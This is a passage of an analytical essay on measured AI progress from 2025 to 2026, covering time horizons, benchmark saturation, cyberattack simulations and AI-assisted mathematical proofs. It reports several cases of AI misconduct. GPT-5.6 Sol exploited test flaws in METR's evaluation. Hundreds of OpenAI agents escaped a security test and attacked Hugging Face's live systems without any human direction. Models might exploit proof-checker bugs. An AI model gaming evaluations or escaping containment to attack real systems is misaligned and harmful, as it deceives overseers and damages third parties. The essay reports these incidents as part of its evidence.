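| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the new results show the returning programmers going from slower to faster with AI, but both of the new intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become so reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI, and one admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the jobs for which the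 coin toss had ruled out AI.

The trial therefore lost many of the people and jobs that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off people who would have agreed to do half their work without AI at the higher rate. And programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long any one job had taken. METR believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

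### How frequent releases hid a large change

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, about 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, and about 24 points above GPT-4. Someone who had used o3 since April would have had to look hard for the improvement, while someone switching from the original GPT-4 would have seen one eight times as large.

Those 24 points came in at least eight steps, because the six record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to o1, then o3, and then GPT-5 each raised the best score. The steps averaged about 3 points and none was larger than 6, so GPT-5's was ordinary. If the companies hadn't released the seven models in between, the public would have seen the best score rise from 125.8 to 150 in one step.

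GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was similar in size to GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Epoch AI compared the two generations on individual benchmarks and found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps over their predecessors. But OpenAI had released only one major model, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might have muted the sense of a single dramatic advance.

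GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the gap between it and GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 17 to 35 points. Even 17 points is several times the 3-point gain from o3 to GPT-5. That 3-point gain was also below the recent trend. Epoch AI finds a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, which would amount to nearly 5 points over the four months between o3 and GPT-5.

Frequent releases explain why so many people missed the change, but they only partly answer Newport's argument. He knew about the models in between and listed several, but complained that the gains were narrow. The ECI can't show whether he was right about that, though it does rule out the claim that the best systems of August 2025 were no more capable than those of 2023.

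Mowshowitz similarly argued that GPT-5 was "very much on trend" and far better than GPT-4, though he thought that OpenAI had botched the launch and that the model was only an incremental improvement on o3. He compared the claim that GPT-5 had shown AGI was not imminent to dismissing a November 2019 pandemic warning as a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you know is ill.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, also used the pandemic comparison in his late-September essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He wrote that people compare two consecutive models in conversation, notice little difference and conclude that AI has plateaued. He looked instead at the length of tasks that models could complete, a measure on which METR had found GPT-5 in line with the existing trend. Extrapolating that trend, he predicted that models would be able to work on their own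 for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026.

Schrittwieser's employer stood to gain from such a forecast, and extrapolating a trend can't show when it will end. Epidemics stop growing exponentially too. But unlike most claims made that summer, his forecast included a number and a date, so anyone could check it within a year.

### How common the belief was among researchers

Those who doubted the industry's promises could also cite a survey. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field that included answers from 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% of respondents said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

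The survey result is good evidence that many researchers rejected the view Marcus had been attacking since 2022. It is much weaker evidence about a stall, because the question was about AGI, not whether models would keep improving. Respondents may also have understood "current approaches" differently, with some thinking only of larger pre-training runs and others including reasoning models, which were six months old when the report appeared.

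Anyone who believed that current methods had already stopped improving would presumably have been among the 76% of respondents who said that scaling them up was unlikely to produce AGI. The share who believed in a stall could therefore have been anywhere from close to zero to 76%. The respondents also answered at least five months before GPT-5 launched, so the survey can't show whether the launch changed any researcher's mind.

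## Late 2025 to spring 2026: measurements of the rate of progress

Schrittwieser based his forecast of an eight-hour day on METR's time horizons, which became the main public record of how fast AI was improving over the following winter. In January, one of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, but thought many readers overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

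### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and get the same instructions as the AI agents. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, because one very slow person distorts it less than they would an ordinary average. If nobody finishes a task, or nobody tries it, a researcher estimates the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so that a program can mark them.

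Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and p is the model's chance of success. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which together imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives the model an 81% chance of success on a task that takes a person one hour, 56% on an eight-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

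To get a rate of progress, METR takes the models that set records and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log2(h) = a + d / T

where d is the release date and a is a constant. Each increase of one in log2(h) is a doubling, so T is the doubling time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, describes the new set of 228 tasks, up from 170, with 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. These are some of the leading models since GPT-4, with later results added:

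| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | at least 16 hours |

METR gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

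The doubling time depends heavily on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although the models are mostly the same. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets of tasks and found that a model one doubling ahead on the old tasks was about 1.2 doublings ahead on the new ones. Dividing 165 days by 1.2 gives about 137, so this effect could explain most of the difference. It can't explain why later starting dates give faster growth, because the old tasks show the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days.

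METR found a mistake in its own calculation soon afterwards. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the software had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallow curve fitted to the model's results on those tasks reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. In the first table, only the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from after the correction.

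A 20% cut in a model's horizon removes about a third of one doubling. The horizon doubled six times in the 560 days between GPT-4o, at about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. If Opus 4.5's horizon is cut by the full 20%, the doubling time becomes 99 days. The correction therefore has very little effect on the trend, though it matters a good deal when quoting a single model's horizon.

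Schrittwieser's forecast did well. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's measure in February, well before his mid-2026 deadline. On the tasks METR has not published, its horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, just short of eight hours. His forecast was also about how long models would work on their own, which the horizon does not measure.

### How Epoch AI tested for a change of pace

Epoch AI's index uses different data but a similar curve. For each model and benchmark, it assumes that

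score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these values together, looking for the set that best reproduces the published scores. Old and new models rarely take the same tests, but overlaps connect them. If one benchmark links GPT-4 to a model from 2024 and a harder one links that model to GPT-5, the fit can place all three on one scale.

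Suppose α is 0.1 for some benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models 10, 20 and 30 points more capable score 73%, 88% and 95%. The score flattens even as capability rises steadily, so the index needs harder tests to separate the best models. C corresponds to the logarithm of h in METR's formula, so a gain of a constant number of points a year is the same kind of trend as a constant doubling time.

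Epoch AI looked for an acceleration by fitting the best scores over time with a line that could change slope once. The change fell in April 2024. From then until December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than the earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The ratio is less certain than the recent rate. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable parameters, so a better fit alone is weak evidence of acceleration. The early scores are also imprecise, and the slow stretch after GPT-4, just before the bend, lowers the earlier rate. Some of the acceleration may be a recovery from an unusually slow year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, a period that includes the slow stretch, the best score rose by an average of 10 points a year.

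Estimates of the recent rate agree more closely. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024, and the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since GPT-5's release in August 2025. Even if progress had continued at the earlier 8 points a year without accelerating, it would have been too substantial to call a stall.

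### The change in coding models in November 2025

Many programmers date the improvement more precisely, to November 2025. In less than two weeks that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. People increasingly used these models as coding agents, which write code, run it, read the errors and try again. In January, Willison (2026) called November an inflection point. He thought the models had improved only a little, but enough to solve many harder programming problems. He used GPT-5.2 to port an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours.

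Willison collected similar accounts from others. Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some exceptions he did not specify. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, began with simple programs for collecting YouTube data and ended up rewriting much of scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another language. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in The New York Times about converting a large, awkward data set for a friend. He would once have charged $350,000 for the job, and it would have taken a small team four to six months. He now did such work in his spare time on a $200-a-month plan.

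The measurements don't show a jump that month. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 77.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. That benchmark was close to saturation and partly defective, so the small gain means little. But METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 was also unremarkable. If the horizon had grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes at either of the recent doubling times, a record-setting model in late November would have reached between 380 and 500 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 320, though the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include all of these values.

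A steady improvement in an agent can feel sudden, because the agent is only worth using once it succeeds often enough to save you time. Suppose that a job takes you an hour, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and that a failed attempt is worthless. With a success rate of 30%, delegating the job loses you two minutes on average. At 50%, it saves you ten.

These accounts come from enthusiasts or recent converts, and METR's first trial had shown that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up. It's harder to be wrong about having a finished program that you couldn't have written in the time it took. Still, none of the accounts includes a rate of progress. Even Willison was unsure at first, and on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5 he wrote that new models had become difficult to evaluate.

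### The competing hypothesis

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that a levelling-off fitted METR's data at least as well as exponential growth did. They used the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, measured on METR's older set of tasks.

The simpler version fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows fastest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had said that a sigmoid would put the inflection far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection. The best horizons around that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

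The more interesting version separates two technologies:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base ability comes from pre-training and ordinary post-training. Reasoning ability is zero for a model that has not been trained to reason. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning adds little to a weak base model and more to a strong one.

They then prove, for a simplified version, that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. Suppose there are k technologies. Each grows by a constant factor per unit of time long before its inflection, so the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single technology. As each technology levels off, it stops contributing and growth slows a little. After the last inflection, the product has little room left to grow. An observer who saw only the product could mistake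 a series of separate inventions for a law of growth, and would be surprised when no new invention arrived.

On this account, the best estimates of the inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability, the same month as the reports about Orion, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

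Ge and colleagues make a better case for a plateau than most, because they accept that recent gains were large, explain them and predict when they will end. Their statistical support is weaker, because they judged the curves by squared error in minutes, on the same models they used to fit them. A 10% error is about half a minute for GPT-4 and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so after squaring, the error for the newer model counts roughly a thousand times as much. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models. METR fits logarithms, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that their main model has more parameters than METR's, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

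METR objects to sigmoids because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but not to rule out a ceiling altogether.

The simple sigmoid failed less than two weeks after the date on the preprint, when Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of almost 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling the curve implied. Opus 4.5 had already scored 289 minutes on the older tasks, although the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. METR's newer tasks give higher values for strong models (55% higher for GPT-5), but that difference is far too small to explain Opus 4.6's result.

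Those results do not refute the two-part model, which predicted rapid growth until the summer. The later evidence goes against it, but comes from other measures. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, though its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capability on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that such an index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

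In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this reading. The dispute hardly matters for the claim that progress has stalled, because on both readings progress continues at least as fast as before.

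OpenAI's base models improved very little between GPT-4 and the start of 2026, as Ge and colleagues supposed, but the models' loss then fell seven times as fast. This is also a problem for the base half of Ge and colleagues' model, because growth on a sigmoid can only slow down after the inflection. Loss is not quite what they mean by base ability, and they could call the change a new breakthrough. But their theory allows for breakthroughs without predicting when they will happen, so with enough of them it would fit any history.

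METR reached the opposite conclusion about the near future. It told Anthropic's readers that it had seen no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It added that it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this assessment.

### The limits of the time horizon

A time horizon for an AI model from after July 2026 would be the natural test of the two-part model, but by then METR's tasks were too easy. METR (2026) had already described the new set as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. Of the 31 tasks expected to take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

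The human times are also imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, because overestimation moves tasks into that group. These overestimates tend to inflate the horizons of the best models.

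Opus 4.6 shows how much the choices matter:

| Method | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model has a better record but a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. METR's formula can fit these failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

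The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a few public tasks about machine-learning research, at which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

The estimate for any single model is uncertain by a factor of two or more. Opus 4.5's interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes and GPT-5's from 117 to 480. Because these intervals mostly overlap, it is hard to say which of two neighbouring models is better, or whether progress sped up between them. But even the lowest figure in the table for Opus 4.6 is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon, and no reasonable choice of method would show a plateau.

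The method stopped producing a usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. Cheating here includes exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Tabbit (2026), a site that lists test results, also gives a third value of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

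The values differ so much because so few of the tasks are long. If the disputed attempts count as successes, Sol has hardly any failures left, and the curve falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond METR's longest task. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Someone could have used the same evaluation to claim either a stall or an explosion, because the lowest value showed no rise in horizons since Opus 4.6 in February, while the highest showed a more than twentyfold rise in under five months.

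A better set of long tasks would not fix every problem. METR compares the models it tests with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, but a permanent employee who knows the code would often be much faster. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter.

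METR has since changed its approach. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of philosophical arguments to assess. On 20 November it published a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update came four and a half months after the date when the two-part model and METR's line should have diverged.

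The update also included work that requires judgment, where models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who in December 2024 had thought it premature to declare scaling dead, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the weak results did not surprise him.

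## April to November 2026: results in security, abstract puzzles and mathematics

Like METR, other organisations ran out of hard tasks in 2026. Between April and November, AI systems scored close to the maximum on tests of hacking, abstract puzzles and mathematics that almost every earlier model had failed. They also solved mathematical problems that no person had solved.

### Simulated network attacks

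The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses short hacking exercises to examine specific skills. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

A real attack requires many of these skills in sequence, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. One version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The newer version was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulations.

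Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. If the two had been equally capable, the newer one would still have led by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. A small real improvement can also look large on a test like this. If a single failed step ruined the attack, a model would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 times in 10.

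AISI had also been estimating how long it took for the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete to double. Its first estimate was eight months, which it shortened to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier trends by so much that, according to The Decoder, it became doubtful whether reliable forecasts were possible. The two models had also saturated AISI's tests.

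The main weakness of these results is that taking over a simulated network doesn't show that a model could take over one whose owners were watching for intruders. But in July, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal security test took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that no person had directed them to do so. A single incident doesn't give a success rate, though, and a swarm of hundreds is hard to compare with one model in a test.

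### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

AI systems improved on puzzles that sceptics had been able to cite as easy for people but hard for AI. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of coloured-grid puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

The cost had fallen sharply as scores rose. On the original ARC-AGI-1, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% at $0.17 per puzzle. The o3 preview of December 2024 had scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, about 27,000 times as much. This supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord that answers that are very expensive now may soon be cheap.

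ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. These are some of the best scores that ARC Prize has verified:

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
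| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.0% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game's state, records events and carries out the model's moves. The record of a long game can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so software has to select what the model sees. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the provider adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the record.

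ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't reflect progress over time. It suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra often lost points under the standard harness because it lost track of what it had learned, and less often because it couldn't work out the game. With OpenAI's features, better record-keeping also cut the cost of the whole test from $24,200 to $4,100.

The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize uses it that way. The higher score may be more useful for judging what the best available system can do, because customers also use models with software around them. Progress had not stalled on either score, since even the standard one rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months.

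A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not make a system an AGI, and ARC Prize did not claim that it did. Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI trained its models on similar games. Still, François Chollet called GPT-6 Astra a step change, according to Alberto Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Chollet created the ARC tests and had long doubted that models could pass them through scaling alone. Romero expects the next version of the test in early 2027.

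### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath was the mathematical test with the most room for improvement. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the test, and the hardest set, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set. It later solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported.

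Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The test had therefore understated what models could do, but it can't have done so by much at the start. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, and the best model of July 2025 scored far below that.

FrontierMath has two other weaknesses. A program checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for an answer it cannot prove. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, as Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025. Neither weakness applies to a machine-checked proof of an open problem, because the proof itself is checked and nobody had a solution beforehand.

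### From the zeta function to Navier–Stokes

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where this sum has no finite value. The points where the function equals zero determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line.

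Claude proved that more than 66% of these zeros are on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it started with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that the people in charge did little more than encourage it, telling it at one point to "believe in itself".

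The employee left every mathematical choice to Claude, but two of Anthropic's own mathematicians were needed afterwards to study the work and relate it to earlier research. Another employee worked with Claude to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. An independent proof by a different method later reached the same bounds.

OpenAI followed on 8 September with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite. About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to produce a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The run produced about 130 billion tokens, some 4,000 times as many as Claude had written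 on the zeta function.

The Navier–Stokes proof covers some versions of the problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, but not the one most people have in mind, which has no outside force. The institute said the problem "has apparently been settled". Human reviewers had not finished checking the 166-page report in September. By November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but hadn't fully vetted it, according to AFP's *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

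The source of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for about a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They posted their own results the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his conversations with Codex. If OpenAI knew which approach was working, its agents still had to find the proof, but they would have had much less to discover.

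On 11 September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against using mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI. They called the companies' push "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They probably would not have needed to object if the systems had been failing. In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the rest could contain errors.

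### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note dates the work to between 6 October and 16 November and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that day, "I don't think any human was about to find this." He had not yet seen a manuscript, and no outsider had verified the claim.

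That changed within a day. In a joint statement, Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had checked four things:

1. **The formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis.** Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts had examined. In ordinary notation, it states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
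2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib, in case the files had quietly redefined something.
4. **Every step is valid.** Lean's kernel, the small program that applies its logical rules, accepted the proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

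University mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland published results from MIT on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein published results from the University of Waterloo a day later, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

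AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof-checking software during 2026, and some people reasonably feared that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

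Machine checking does not give mathematicians an explanation. Alpöge admitted he had not mastered large parts of the argument. He wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*) that he did not understand the proof yet, but that it would very likely satisfy him too because it had passed the computer's check.

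On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks finished the next day, and all six checking programs accepted the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the shorter version came with a warning that no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein was also writing an explanation in conventional mathematical language, with help from three companies' AI systems. His draft had reached 265 pages but relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove.

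By 1 December two longer explanations were available, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but nobody had completed an independent human review, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Many independent programs had checked the proof, so the theorem was almost certainly true, but no one could yet explain the whole proof. The Clay Institute's $1 million prize requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof covers the generalised hypothesis for only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though headlines often left this out.

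The result is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone than the August result, because Alpöge is a number theorist and worked with Claude for weeks. But it is still very strong evidence against a stall. People had tried to solve this problem for 167 years, so the answer could not have been in the training data, and an unreleased Claude had tried and failed in August. Successes reach the public more reliably than failures, so these announcements don't show how often such attempts work.

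### GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on the ECI and scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous record was 20%. Yet most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative. He described Astra as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom", because it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

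Every, a company whose 30 employees test new models on their own work, reported that nobody on its team loved Astra and that no one who tried it switched back to it. They thought its writing had got worse and said it stopped too early when asked to build a whole program. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

People with hard technical problems were often much happier. One user said Astra had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Others avoided talking to Astra directly and had Claude give it tasks. Another customer turned to Astra only when the cheaper Sol failed, and found he needed Astra less and less.

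These comments come from people who chose to post them, so they can't show how typical each experience was. The complaint also differs from the August 2025 one about GPT-5's cold manner, because a model that gets worse at working out what someone wants has become less capable in that respect. But it does not show that the best systems had got worse, because many of the same users preferred Claude. Google's new Gemini Neon was also getting very good reviews, though Mowshowitz notes that Google employees had amplified most of them. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Gemini Neon unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis of the results.

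### What the tests leave out

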